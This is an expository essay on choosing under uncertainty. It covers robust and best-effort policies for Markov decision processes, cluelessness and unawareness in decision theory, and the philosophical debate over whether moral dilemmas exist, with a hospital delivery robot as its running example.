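Abate and colleagues took the term "best-effort" from game theory, but operations researchers had already noticed the same problem. Iancu and Trichakis point out in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014) that a solution with the best worst case may be needlessly poor in other cases. They call a robust solution Pareto robustly optimal if no other solution does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains the name by treating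 each scenario as a separate objective. A solution is Pareto optimal when one can't improve it on one objective without making it worse on another.

*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a two-step method. The planner first finds the best possible worst-case value. The planner then chooses the plan that performs best in a particular scenario from the uncertainty set, such as the most expected one, considering only plans that achieve that worst-case value.

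The second scenario must be in the interior of the set, not on its edge. Iancu and Trichakis study linear problems, in which the difference in value between two solutions is a linear function of the uncertain quantities. Suppose solution $y$ is at least as good as solution $x$ everywhere and better somewhere. If they were equal at an interior scenario, moving from it towards a scenario where $y$ is better would favour $y$, so moving in the opposite direction would make $y$ worse than $x$. Since $y$ is never worse, it must be better at the interior scenario, and the second optimisation would not have selected $x$.

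Later papers extend the idea to problems in which the planner makes some decisions now and others after learning more. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) defines Pareto optimality for these two-stage problems. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) proves that there is always a first decision that is Pareto optimal in this sense. In its facility-location example, these solutions did significantly better outside the worst case than ordinary robust solutions, and better than solutions that were Pareto optimal only in the one-stage sense.

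A robot's return over many steps is usually not linear in the transition probabilities. In the desk example the return is a curve, because a robot that fails to get a job returns to the same state and tries again. Two curves can touch at an interior point without crossing, so equal returns at one interior model don't rule out dominance. Abate and colleagues therefore compare the slopes of the returns as well as their values.

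### Finding an optimal robust best-effort policy

Their algorithm narrows down the policies in stages:

1. Use robust value iteration to find all the robust policies. If there is only one, it is also best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would be robust too.
2. Among the remaining policies, keep those with the highest return under the most favourable transition probabilities in the set. If only one is left, it is best-effort, because a policy that dominated it would have at least as high a best case.
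3. Otherwise, take any remaining policy and find its worst-case and best-case transition probabilities. In each state, keep the actions whose return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. If several policies still remain, compare slopes at the best case and keep the actions with the lowest slope. When two returns reach the same value at the end of a line, the one rising more slowly there was higher just before the end.
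5. Return any policy that is left.

In the desk example, the first step keeps every policy. The second step keeps only the policy of always waiting at the second desk, since it is worth 6.21 at $\xi=0.5$ and every other policy is worth less. Comparing slopes at $\xi=0$ would give the same answer, since the return rises there at a rate of about 32.7 per unit of $\xi$ at the second desk and 16.4 at the first.

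The last two steps work because the return is a ratio of two linear functions when only the transition probabilities out of a single state change. Two such ratios are equal everywhere along a straight line if their values and slopes agree at both ends. Policies that remain tied after the fourth step are therefore equal all along the line from the worst case to the best. If this line passes through the interior of the set, a policy that does better than another tied policy on one side of the line must do worse on the other side, so neither dominates.

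This is why the algorithm requires that, for each state, the line through the worst-case and best-case probabilities either pass through the interior of that state's uncertainty set or contain the whole set. The desk example meets this condition because its set is a line segment, with $\xi$ running from 0 to 0.5. The condition fails if the set is a triangle and the worst and best cases are two of its corners, since the line then runs along an edge. When this happens, Abate and colleagues move the best-case point slightly so that the line enters the interior, and rank the robust policies by their return at the new point.

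### Tests on slippery grids

Abate and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If the agent slips, it stays where it is, and if it hits an obstacle, it goes back to the start. It has two ways of moving in each direction: one with a fixed probability of slipping, and another whose probability of slipping may be lower but is never higher. The two tie in the worst case, but the second is the better choice.

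The difference can affect how many steps a route takes. An obstacle-free route of 18 moves takes 24 steps on average if the agent slips 25% of the time, but about 21 if the second way of moving has a true slipping probability of 15%.

In the first tests, Abate and colleagues used PRISM, a popular program for analysing Markov decision processes, and varied the order in which its input listed the two ways of moving. On grids with 10,000 states, PRISM's robust policy used the better way in 21% of states when that way was always listed second, 39% when the order was random and 85% when it was always listed first. After a second run that optimised for the best case, the policy used the better way in every state. The second run raised the total time from about 2 seconds to about 4 on grids with 100 states, but by only about 11% on the largest grids, where the first run took around 50 seconds.

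They also wrote their own planner for s-rectangular sets. Without a tie-break, it used the better way in none, about half or all of the states, depending on the order. Adding either a best-case optimisation or a comparison of slopes was enough for it to find the better way in every state. On grids with 900 states, optimising for the best case raised the time from about 163 to 274 seconds, while comparing slopes raised it only to about 172.

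Taking the first option on a list is harmless when two options have exactly the same expected utility. Here the options tied only in the worst case, and when the better one was listed second, taking the first missed an improvement in most states without making the worst case any better. We can't tell from the tests how common this is, because Abate and colleagues put a better way of moving in every state. They report how often the policies used it, but not how many steps it saved.

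### Near-ties and several best-effort policies

The best-effort test changes nothing when there is only one robust policy, even if that policy is very cautious. Suppose waiting at the second desk uses battery power worth 0.01 a minute. If no jobs ever arrive, a robot that always waits there loses 0.1 in total. Always waiting at the first desk is then the only robust policy, so it is best-effort. Yet at $\xi=0.5$ the second desk is worth about 6.17, compared with 4.5 for the first. Abate and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies whose worst case is close to the best possible. This would help, but someone would have to decide how much of the guarantee the robot may give up.

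There may also be several robust policies that are best-effort. Suppose the robot can use either of two lifts. A delivery by the left lift is worth 9 if the lift is fast and 5 if it is slow, while a delivery by the right lift is worth 8 if that lift is fast and 5 if it is slow. If the robot knows nothing about how often either lift is fast, both have a worst case of 5. Neither dominates the other, because each is better when it is fast and the other is slow.

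The algorithm selects the left lift because its best case is higher. It applies Γ-maximax to the policies that Γ-maximin leaves tied, and this may not be what the robot's owner wants. If the left lift is fast one time in ten and the right lift nine times in ten, the left is worth 5.4 and the right 7.7. An owner with a rough idea of these chances could use it to break the tie instead. Abate and colleagues plan to study the case where a planner has a probability distribution over the models in the set.

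### When the uncertainties are linked

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every such problem quickly. Grand-Clément presents a proof that takes a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and turns it into this one.

There may also be no policy that is best from every starting point. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, the same unknown probability $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, affects two rooms. In the first room, the robot gets $1-p$. In the second, it can stop and get 0, or take a gamble worth $2p-1$. If it starts in the second room, it should stop, because the gamble could be worth as little as −1. But if it is equally likely to start in either room, it should take the gamble half the time, which gives

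$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is. If it always stopped in the second room, it would guarantee nothing, because $p$ might be 1. The gamble is useful as a hedge, since it pays most when the first room pays least.

Designers can restore rectangularity by treating the two rooms as if each had its own unknown probability. The planner would then allow for $p=1$ in the first room and $p=0$ in the second, although these can't both be true. The robot would always stop in the second room and lose the guaranteed 0.25. This trade-off is hard to avoid because, as Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets in general let a planner compute worst-case returns by methods like robust value iteration. The definition of a best-effort policy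 still makes sense for other sets, but Abate and colleagues' algorithm doesn't work for them because it relies on changing one state's probabilities at a time.

The robot may also need memory. At the two doors, it does best by remembering that it has already tried the left one. If it had to use the same lottery at every attempt, it could guarantee only about 0.93, by trying the left door 87% of the time. The set in this example is s-rectangular but not convex, because it contains two models but no mixtures of them. When an s-rectangular set is convex and includes its boundary, some robust policy needs no memory.

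### When the set of models is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the set containing the true model. If designers estimate the set from data by a method that captures the true model 95% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that a robust policy's expected return will be no lower than its calculated worst case. Widening the set raises this probability but can create ties. The desks tie only because the set includes $\xi=0$. If the designers could rule out values below 0.05, the second desk would have the better worst case, 1.41 compared with 0.76.

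The best-effort comparison can also go wrong if every model in the set shares a mistake. The robot prefers the second desk because, in every model, jobs arrive there twice as often. If they actually arrive half as often, it will wait at the worse desk. Comparing the models also won't reveal that a robot waiting at the second desk might block a fire door if none of them includes that possibility.

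## Outcomes the model leaves out

The missing fire door is an example of unawareness, in which an agent's model leaves out some possible states or outcomes. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) also counts an agent as unaware of an outcome if it has thought of it only in terms too coarse to say how good it would be, such as "something goes wrong in corridor B."

Widening the range of probabilities can't account for a state missing from the model, such as the wet floor in corridor B, because every probability distribution in a credal set assigns a total probability of 1 to the states in the model.

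Economists usually model unawareness by describing a larger set of states and letting the agent see only part of it. Hammond (2026) considers a more severe limitation, in which decision trees grow over time in ways that nobody can model fully and accurately. The robot's designers face both problems. They know about wet floors and can add them to the table, but they can't add anything they haven't thought of.

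The designers can add a column called "something else". Suppose they give it a probability of 5% and think that either corridor could then be worth anything from −100 to 20. At $p=0.9$, corridor A was worth 9 and corridor B was worth 8 before the change. Now A is worth between 3.55 and 9.55, and B between 2.6 and 8.6. A is still better if its value in the new column is less than 19 below B's, but the designers have no evidence about whether it is, so adding the column has left the two corridors unranked.

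### Treating the unknown effects as cancelling

The designers might answer that they know of no reason "something else" would be worse in one corridor than in the other. If they therefore give it the same average value in both, A scores 0.95 higher.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends this kind of reasoning with the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can determine which child. Everything that child does then counts among the consequences of helping.

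Greaves doesn't think these effects fade with time or actually cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average. This distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So you can't know whether helping will turn out better than walking on.

You can still compare their expected values. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two unforeseeable effects with values $V(E_1)$ and $V(E_2)$. Perhaps helping leads to $E_1$ and walking on leads to $E_2$, or perhaps it is the other way round. If you have no more reason to believe one than the other and give each a probability of $q$, their contribution to the difference in expected value is

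$$q\,[V(E_1)-V(E_2)]+q\,[V(E_2)-V(E_1)]=0$$

The same goes for every other such pair, which leaves only the foreseeable effects to decide between the acts.

This argument depends on a principle of indifference, that you should give equal probabilities to possibilities your evidence doesn't distinguish. James Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it gives inconsistent answers. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because you can think of ten colours.

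Greaves accepts that the principle fails in general, but thinks some restricted version must be right. People rely on one when they give heads a probability of one half for a coin they know nothing about, and statisticians do when they start a medical trial with a "flat" distribution. Nobody has worked out exactly where the restricted principle applies. Still, for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does, and it is hard to see what could justify giving the two different probabilities.

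### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady example a case of simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

The robot's corridors could easily be like this. Corridor B is longer, so more can go wrong there, but more staff use it, so the robot would get help sooner. These reasons aren't mirror images, since you can't turn one into the other by swapping the names of the corridors. The symmetry argument therefore doesn't apply, and Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires equal probabilities merely because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness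 is a bigger problem than she believes.)

Let $d$ be the foreseeable advantage of one act over another. In simple cluelessness, the unknown effects contribute nothing to the expected difference, so any $d$ above zero, however small, settles the choice. In complex cluelessness, their contribution might range from $-u$ to $u$ over the credal set, and the first act is better under every probability function in the set only if $d$ is greater than $u$.

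Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that $u$ can be enormous. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average of about $7,500 per wish, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation achieved something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. The foreseeable effects clearly favour the nets.

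But saving children's lives also affects the size of the population. Some studies find that parents respond by having fewer children, which offsets the lives saved, and others find only a partial offset. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies that changing the risk by one in $10^{16}$ matters at least as much as one life.

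If some members of a donor's credal set favour one charity and others favour the other, maximality permits either donation. E-admissibility does too, because the two rules agree whenever there are only two options. Mogensen admits he can't prove that a rational donor's probabilities must be so spread out, and relies on the intuition that they should be. He also claims only that we can't rule out maximality, not that it is correct.

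DiGiovanni concludes more generally that if you care equally about everyone who will ever exist, your understanding of the consequences is too coarse to justify preferring any act to any other on that basis. He rejects the idea that the unknown effects cancel out, because discovering a new effect should change what you expect of the ones you haven't discovered. For instance, if the robot's designers learn about the wet floor, they should suspect that corridor B has other hidden problems.

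This doesn't show that assuming symmetry was a mistake before the discovery. You can reasonably give heads a probability of one half for an unfamiliar coin and then raise it after the first toss lands heads. DiGiovanni's stronger argument is that we have already made many such discoveries, and that we may be more likely to think of possibilities that interest us. This gives us evidence about the unknown effects, but it is hard to interpret.

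He doesn't extend his conclusion to everyday decisions, where people understand the relevant mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. A hospital that has run delivery robots for years probably faces such a decision when it judges them only by their deliveries, but not when it also tries to count their effects on the distant future.

Several critics replied in essays for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the EA Forum, a website about effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, Elliott Thornley won first prize. He argued that an agent can exclude some options even under severe imprecision. If an option isn't best under any member of the credal set, some lottery over the other options has a higher expected value under every member, as happened with corridor D. Jesse Clifton,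 one of the judges, liked the argument but replied that being best under one member is weak support for an option that may look terrible under others.

Magnus Vinding objected that under maximality a single member of the set can remove a preference that holds under all the others. He suggested measuring how far one option is preferable to another, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by half the sum of their widths. For the two corridors with the extra column, this gives $0.95/6\approx0.16$ in favour of A, where a value above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap. Clifton doubts that we know the ends of the ranges well enough to calculate this. We certainly don't in the robot's case, because its ranges came from guesses of 5%, −100 and 20.

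### An impossibility argument

Another essay from the same event, published on 17 August 2026, claims that no way of choosing under unawareness can meet three reasonable conditions. In *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, Pedro Afonso represents the agent's beliefs by a set of possibilities, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every action. The agent may choose at random, and the conditions apply to the probabilities with which it selects each action:

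- Consequentialism: these probabilities depend only on the set of possible consequences. The set has no order, and the actions' names don't matter.
- Swapping: if two actions exchange consequences, they also exchange their probabilities of being chosen.
- Reflective stability: if the agent can either decide in its usual way or let someone else decide differently, it keeps its usual way with certainty. (This applies only if no other choice leads to the same prospects.)

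Imagine that the robot stands at a door with two buttons, A and B. One button opens the door and the other does nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which and assigns no probability to either arrangement. The first two conditions determine how it must choose:

1. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot presses A. It presses B with probability $1-x$.
2. Now swap the cables behind the buttons in both possibilities. By the swapping condition, the robot presses A with probability $1-x$.
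3. The set of possibilities is the same as before, since it still contains one in which A opens the door and one in which B does. By consequentialism, the robot still presses A with probability $x$.
4. So $x=1-x$, and the robot presses each button half the time.

The door therefore has a 50% chance of opening whichever button works. To reach a contradiction, Afonso lets the agent choose who will decide.

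In the first story, the robot can press a button itself or leave the choice to a helper who presses A 75% of the time. In the second, the helper always presses B, and someone tosses a fair coin after the robot has chosen who will decide. If the coin lands heads, whichever of them the robot chose presses a button as before. If it lands tails, the door opens if A is the working button and stays shut if B is, whatever anyone chose.

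| Chance that the door opens | A is the working button | B is the working button |
|---|---|---|
| First story, robot decides | 50% | 50% |
| First story, helper decides | 75% | 25% |
| Second story, robot decides | 75% | 25% |
| Second story, helper decides | 50% | 50% |

For example, if the robot decides in the second story and A is the working button, the door opens half the time after heads and always after tails, or 75% of the time overall.

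Reflective stability requires the robot to choose itself in both stories. In the first, this means taking 50% in both cases over 75% or 25%, and in the second it means the reverse. But both stories offer the same two prospects, so consequentialism requires the same choice in both, and the robot can't meet all three conditions.

A reader objected in the comments that real actions can't swap consequences. If letting the infant Hitler live guarantees the Holocaust and killing him prevents it, the reverse can't also be true. The reply, apparently from Afonso, was that the swap describes a second scenario, which needn't have anything to do with the first. One can picture two buttons and someone switching their cables. The reader had assumed that both descriptions were about the same scenario, and accepted this answer.

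### Which condition to give up

Giving up the swapping condition isn't enough. Suppose the robot always takes the first option on its list, and so always presses A. If it can choose between itself, listed first, and a helper who tosses a fair coin to decide between A and B, reflective stability requires it to choose itself. Choosing itself opens the door for certain if A works and never if B works, while choosing the helper gives a 50% chance either way.

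In a variant of the second story, the door opens after tails only if B is the working button, and the first option is the helper who always presses B. The helper never opens the door if A works and always opens it if B works, while the robot has a 50% chance in both cases. The set of possibilities is the same as in the previous choice, so consequentialism requires the robot to take the first option, which is now the helper, and reflective stability fails again.

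The robot could give up consequentialism and follow a plan. Before the coin toss in Afonso's second story, it could plan to press B after heads, because this would balance the result after tails. It would then have a 50% chance of opening the door in both cases, like the helper. But at the buttons it would act differently from a robot that had never faced the coin toss, even though pressing each button would have the same consequences for both. Elga raised this difficulty with Sally's bets.

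Reflective stability seems the easiest condition to weaken. It requires the robot to choose itself with certainty, but the robot may have no preference between the two prospects, since each gives the door a better chance of opening in one of the two cases. If the condition required only that the robot be permitted to keep its usual way of choosing, the robot could keep it in both stories without contradiction. Pettigrew and colleagues' test for decision theories is weak in the same way. Afonso suggests instead defining reflective stability for groups of equivalent choices.

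He also wonders whether it makes sense to be unaware of a single yes-or-no fact. If the robot thought each button equally likely to work, every option in both stories would give a 50% chance of opening the door. Reflective stability wouldn't apply, because handing over the decision would make no difference. This response is natural when nothing distinguishes the buttons, which is a case of simple cluelessness. It is less convincing if an old wiring diagram favours A and the caretaker remembers B, because the evidence is no longer symmetric. The robot may still have the same two possibilities in its set, in which case the contradiction follows as before.

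Despite the essay's title, its example leaves out no outcomes. The robot knows that the door will open or stay shut and that the buttons might be wired in either of two ways. The argument is about agents that represent their beliefs with sets of probabilities, so it applies to unawareness only if such a set is the right way to represent what a model has left out.

### Planning with a model that may be incomplete

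The designers can use "something else" without giving it a value. The robot arm that Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy built calls for help when the answer is "none of the above", and the delivery robot could do the same when it sees something its model can't explain.

The robot can also compare its predictions with what happens. If it expects 8 from corridor B on every trip and one day gets 0, its model must be wrong, even if nobody knows why. A long record without surprises is some evidence that the model includes the common problems. If a hidden hazard affected one trip in a hundred, the robot would have about a 95% chance of meeting it at least once in 300 independent trips.

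Rare disasters are much harder to find this way. A hazard that affects one trip in 10,000 and lowers that trip's value by 10,000 reduces the expected value of every trip by 1, enough to cancel A's lead over B at $p=0.9$. But the robot would have only about a 3% chance of encountering it in 300 trips. The robot will also miss any harm that its sensors don't record, so if it blocks the fire door every day, its log may still contain only successful deliveries.

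Sometimes the agent already has the information it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West models unawareness this way and argues that agents can estimate it and use the estimate to decide how long to deliberate. This would help a robot that has the fire doors on its map but hasn't checked whether its waiting place is in front of one, though more deliberation wouldn't reveal a door that is missing from the map.

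Another precaution is to prefer actions that the robot can undo. Suppose it can store a crate in either of two places, both worth 8 according to its model. Some unforeseen problem may make the chosen place unsuitable, at a loss of 20. In the first place, the robot can move the crate for 2 before any damage is done, but in the second the crate has to stay. Let $h$ be the probability of such a problem, the same for both places. The expected values are

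$$\text{first place: } 8-2h\qquad\qquad \text{second place: } 8-20h$$

The first place is better for every $h$ above zero, so the robot can use reversibility to break the tie without estimating how likely the problem is. It would need an estimate if the first place were otherwise worth less than the second. For example, if the first place were worth only 7.1, it would be better only when $h$ is more than 5%.

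Designers can account for side effects by subtracting a small penalty from an option's score for every change the task doesn't require. If two routes otherwise tie and one involves pushing a trolley aside, a delivery robot will take the other, even if nobody has told it why the trolley is there. But if the penalty is large, the robot may refuse useful deliveries.

Both precautions depend on the same model whose errors they are meant to guard against. A robot can't count a change to something it doesn't represent, and it may wrongly think that it can undo an action. For example, it may treat blocking the fire door as reversible because it can always move away, but moving won't help anyone who needed the door while it was blocked.

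## Whether an unranked choice is a moral dilemma

If the hospital sends its robot down the quick corridor, patients lose sleep, and if it uses the quiet one, someone waits longer for a delivery. People might call this a moral dilemma, but philosophers usually mean something narrower by the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives these conditions:

- The agent is required to do each of two acts.
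- The agent can do each of them.
- The agent cannot do both.
- Neither requirement overrides the other.

An example from Plato's *Republic* meets every condition except the last. A friend lends you a weapon, goes mad and asks for it back. You ought to return what you borrow, and you ought to protect people from harm, but the duty to prevent harm is clearly stronger. You face a conflict, but you do nothing wrong by keeping the weapon. In a dilemma, whichever act you chose, you would fail to do something you were required to do.

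### Not knowing, being free to choose, and being bound to both

Let $OA$ mean that the agent ought to do A. An agent with no clear instruction to do A or to do B may be in any of these positions:

- It is required to do one particular act and doesn't know which. Either $OA$ or $OB$ is true.
- It may do either act, as long as it does one of them. This is $O(A\lor B)$, without $OA$ or $OB$.
- It is required to do both. $OA$ and $OB$ are both true.

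An agent faces a moral dilemma only if it is required to take both options and can't. If it just doesn't know which option it should take, philosophers call the situation an epistemic conflict, and everyone in the debate agrees that such conflicts occur.

It can be hard to tell whether knowing the consequences would settle someone's choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the fight against the Germans, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. Perhaps he ought to fight if he would make a real difference to the war and ought to stay if he wouldn't. If so, his problem is that he can't foresee the consequences. Others think the two duties are equally weighty, so knowing the consequences wouldn't help him.

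The delivery robot's choice between corridors is easier to classify. It has to deliver the parcel, but nobody requires it to use both corridors. If its duty is to take whichever corridor will turn out better, it can't tell which one that duty requires. If its duty is only to choose sensibly on its evidence, and its decision rule permits both corridors, it may take either. A hospital that has no view on how to trade speed against sleep may also use either route.

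The hospital would be closer to a moral dilemma if it had promised a surgeon that supplies would arrive within five minutes and promised the patients that no robot would pass at night. It would have two duties and no route that fulfilled both. If a life depended on the supplies, the promise to the surgeon would override the promise to the patients, but in a less urgent case perhaps neither promise would override the other.

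The hospital also brought this conflict on itself. Some opponents of dilemmas, such as Alan Donagan, accept that people can create dilemmas by their own wrongdoing, for example by knowingly making incompatible promises. They don't think such dilemmas reveal a deep flaw in moral theory. Other opponents deny that even these cases are dilemmas, because they think morality should tell people what to do now, however they got into trouble.

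### Sophie's choice

The most widely discussed case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and the other will die, and that she must decide which. If she refuses, both will die. One can argue that she faces a genuine dilemma as follows:

1. Sophie is required to save each child, because a parent must protect her children.
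2. She can save either child, but not both.
3. The same duty supports both requirements, and it supports them equally, so neither overrides the other.
4. So she is required to do each of two acts, cannot do both, and has no stronger duty to settle the matter.

Philosophers call Sophie's choice symmetrical because the same rule requires her to save each child. She therefore can't resolve it by following the higher-ranked rule, as one might in other conflicts. She also knows the consequences, because the guard has told her.

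Opponents of dilemmas, such as Michael Zimmerman, reject the first step. They say that Sophie has a single requirement, to save one child or the other, and that she meets it whichever child she saves. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* (Rajczi 2002) describes the view of morality behind this reply. On this view, we are required to do the act with the stronger reasons, and if the reasons for two acts are equal, we are required at most to do one or the other. Being required to do A or B doesn't imply being required to do A, just as a customer who must pay by cash or card needn't pay by cash. Sophie may still have to pick which child to save, and she would violate the requirement if she let both children die by refusing to choose.

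This reply seems right in some similar cases. If you can save only one of two drowning people, few would say you do wrong whichever you save. But *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) sets aside choices among equally needy people when none of them has a particular claim on your help. Sophie's children do have a claim on her. Keeping a promise to one person doesn't keep your promise to another, and a defender of dilemmas can say the same about a parent's duties.

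How we describe what Sophie does may also matter. If we describe it as selecting a child for death, every act open to her may be forbidden. Philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma, and some find the disjunctive reply less convincing here. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, thinks the reply works just as well. On Lane's view, the agent should do the less bad of the two forbidden acts, and if they are equally bad, the agent should do one or the other.

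Lane's answer assumes that we can weigh prohibitions against each other, but we can't if they are absolute. Rajczi argues that even absolute prohibitions won't produce a dilemma if they apply only to things people freely do, such as murder. Someone told to kill one of two innocent people can refuse to kill either. A dilemma also requires an absolute prohibition on *allowing* something. If Sophie must never select a child for death, and must never let her child die when she could prevent it, she breaks a rule whatever she does.

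Rajczi finds no good reason to rule out such prohibitions, though he thinks defenders of dilemmas often choose bad examples. A ban on allowing a million deaths, for instance, seems to depend on the number of deaths, not the kind of act, so it wouldn't be absolute. He also points out that most people think you mustn't murder someone to get food for your starving children, which suggests they don't regard letting the children starve as absolutely forbidden. A defender could insist that both the murder and letting the children starve are absolutely forbidden, but would need an argument beyond the fact that Sophie's situation is terrible.

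Some of the disagreement is about the word "dilemma". Lane contrasts Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's definition, in which neither requirement is overridden, with Daniel Statman's, in which the agent has no right act available. Sophie could be in a dilemma by the first definition and still act rightly by saving either child. The substantive question is whether she does wrong whichever child she saves.

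### Guilt after the choice

Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas are real, citing what people feel after choosing, which philosophers call moral residue. Sophie will feel enormous guilt whichever child she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, then she does wrong either way.

The argument's weak point is its claim that *guilt* is the appropriate feeling. Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she caused, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Regret can hurt as much as guilt, but guilt also includes the belief that one has done wrong. So saying that Sophie should feel guilt, and not only regret, assumes what the argument is supposed to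 prove.

Examining the feeling more closely may not show whether it is guilt. Lane argues that distress begins as a general bad feeling, which people identify as guilt or something else only by thinking about its cause. Someone in Sophie's position might think only that she wishes she hadn't done it.

People can also feel guilt, and owe something to others, when they have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a boy when the boy's sled slides under his car. Bill isn't at fault, but most of us understand his guilt and would find it strange if he calmly said that he had nothing to apologise for. W. D. Ross thought that if you rightly break a minor promise in order to help someone in need, you should still make it up to the person you let down.

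Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, explains the residue differently. When people deliberate, they assume there is an answer, although they don't know that there is. On his account, an agent may reproach herself after an apparent dilemma because her deliberation failed to find an answer. This fits Sartre's student, who agonises over what to do, better than it fits Sophie, whose distress is mostly about her dead child. Convincing proof that she had acted rightly would hardly relieve that distress.

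Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. One answer is that the defeated reason may concern something that still matters, such as the daughter whom Agamemnon sacrifices in Aeschylus's play. That would explain why Sophie grieves after her choice, while nobody who picks one of two identical cans of soup mourns the other. But this explains her grief by what she has lost, and people can lose something precious by acting permissibly.

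### How two requirements lead to a contradiction

The main logical argument against dilemmas combines two requirements with two general principles. The first principle, agglomeration, is that if an agent ought to do $A$ and ought to do $B$, the agent ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can". Let $\Diamond X$ mean that the agent can do $X$.

1. $OA$ and $OB$. The agent ought to do each act.
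2. $\neg\Diamond(A\land B)$. The agent can't do both.
3. $(OA\land OB)\rightarrow O(A\land B)$. This is agglomeration.
4. $O(A\land B)\rightarrow\Diamond(A\land B)$. This is "ought implies can", applied to doing both.
5. $O(A\land B)$, from 1 and 3.
6. $\neg O(A\land B)$, from 2 and 4.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, but lines 1 and 2 alone do not. Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. For example, a defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and be honest with the court. These duties conflict if the client lies under oath, but she could fulfil both in a world where clients never lied under oath.

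Williams kept "ought implies can" and rejected agglomeration. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes his reason: someone aware of such a conflict thinks he ought to do *each* act, but not that he ought to do *both*, just as he can do each but not both. In Williams's account, Agamemnon has a duty to further the expedition against Troy and a duty not to kill his daughter. These duties are logically compatible and conflict only because a goddess is holding up the fleet.

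However, people often need agglomeration. Beirlaen uses the philosopher John Horty's example of Smith, who ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he also ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but the usual proof first combines the two requirements into one. Beirlaen therefore suggests that requirements combine only when the agent can meet them all. Smith can meet both of his, so the conclusion follows, while Sophie's requirements stay separate. This avoids the contradiction, but it gives no independent reason to believe in dilemmas, because the restriction is designed to allow them.

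Other defenders, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, took dilemmas to be counterexamples to "ought implies can". Lane discusses experiments by Chituc and colleagues (2016) that seem to support this view. Participants read stories about people who couldn't do what they had promised, such as meeting a friend on time. In one experiment where the person was to blame for being unable to keep the promise, 60% of participants said he still ought to keep it. But participants tended not to say this when the inability was outside the person's control, and Sophie has no control over her inability to save both children.

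Giving up either principle still leaves a second contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers harder to avoid. Suppose that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever it makes unavoidable. If Sophie saves one child, she can't save the other. So if she ought to save the first, she ought not to save the second. But she also ought to save the second, and it seems no act can be both required and forbidden.

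Defenders of moral dilemmas usually deny that someone required to do an act is also required to do whatever that act makes unavoidable. Others deny that a required act must be permissible. On their view, an act can be permissible as far as the duty to one child is concerned, while the duty to the other child still forbids it. Sayre-McCord finds the disputed principles plausible, but he admits that insisting on them doesn't refute people who reject them, so he offers a moral argument instead.

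His argument starts from the thought that Sophie is a victim, and that calling her a wrongdoer misdescribes her. If a theory allows dilemmas, we can construct a "fairer counterpart" that is the same except when two duties conflict and neither overrides the other. The original theory then requires both acts, $OA\land OB$, while the counterpart requires only one or the other, $O(A\lor B)$. If demanding the impossible is unfair by the original theory's standards, the counterpart is better by those same standards.

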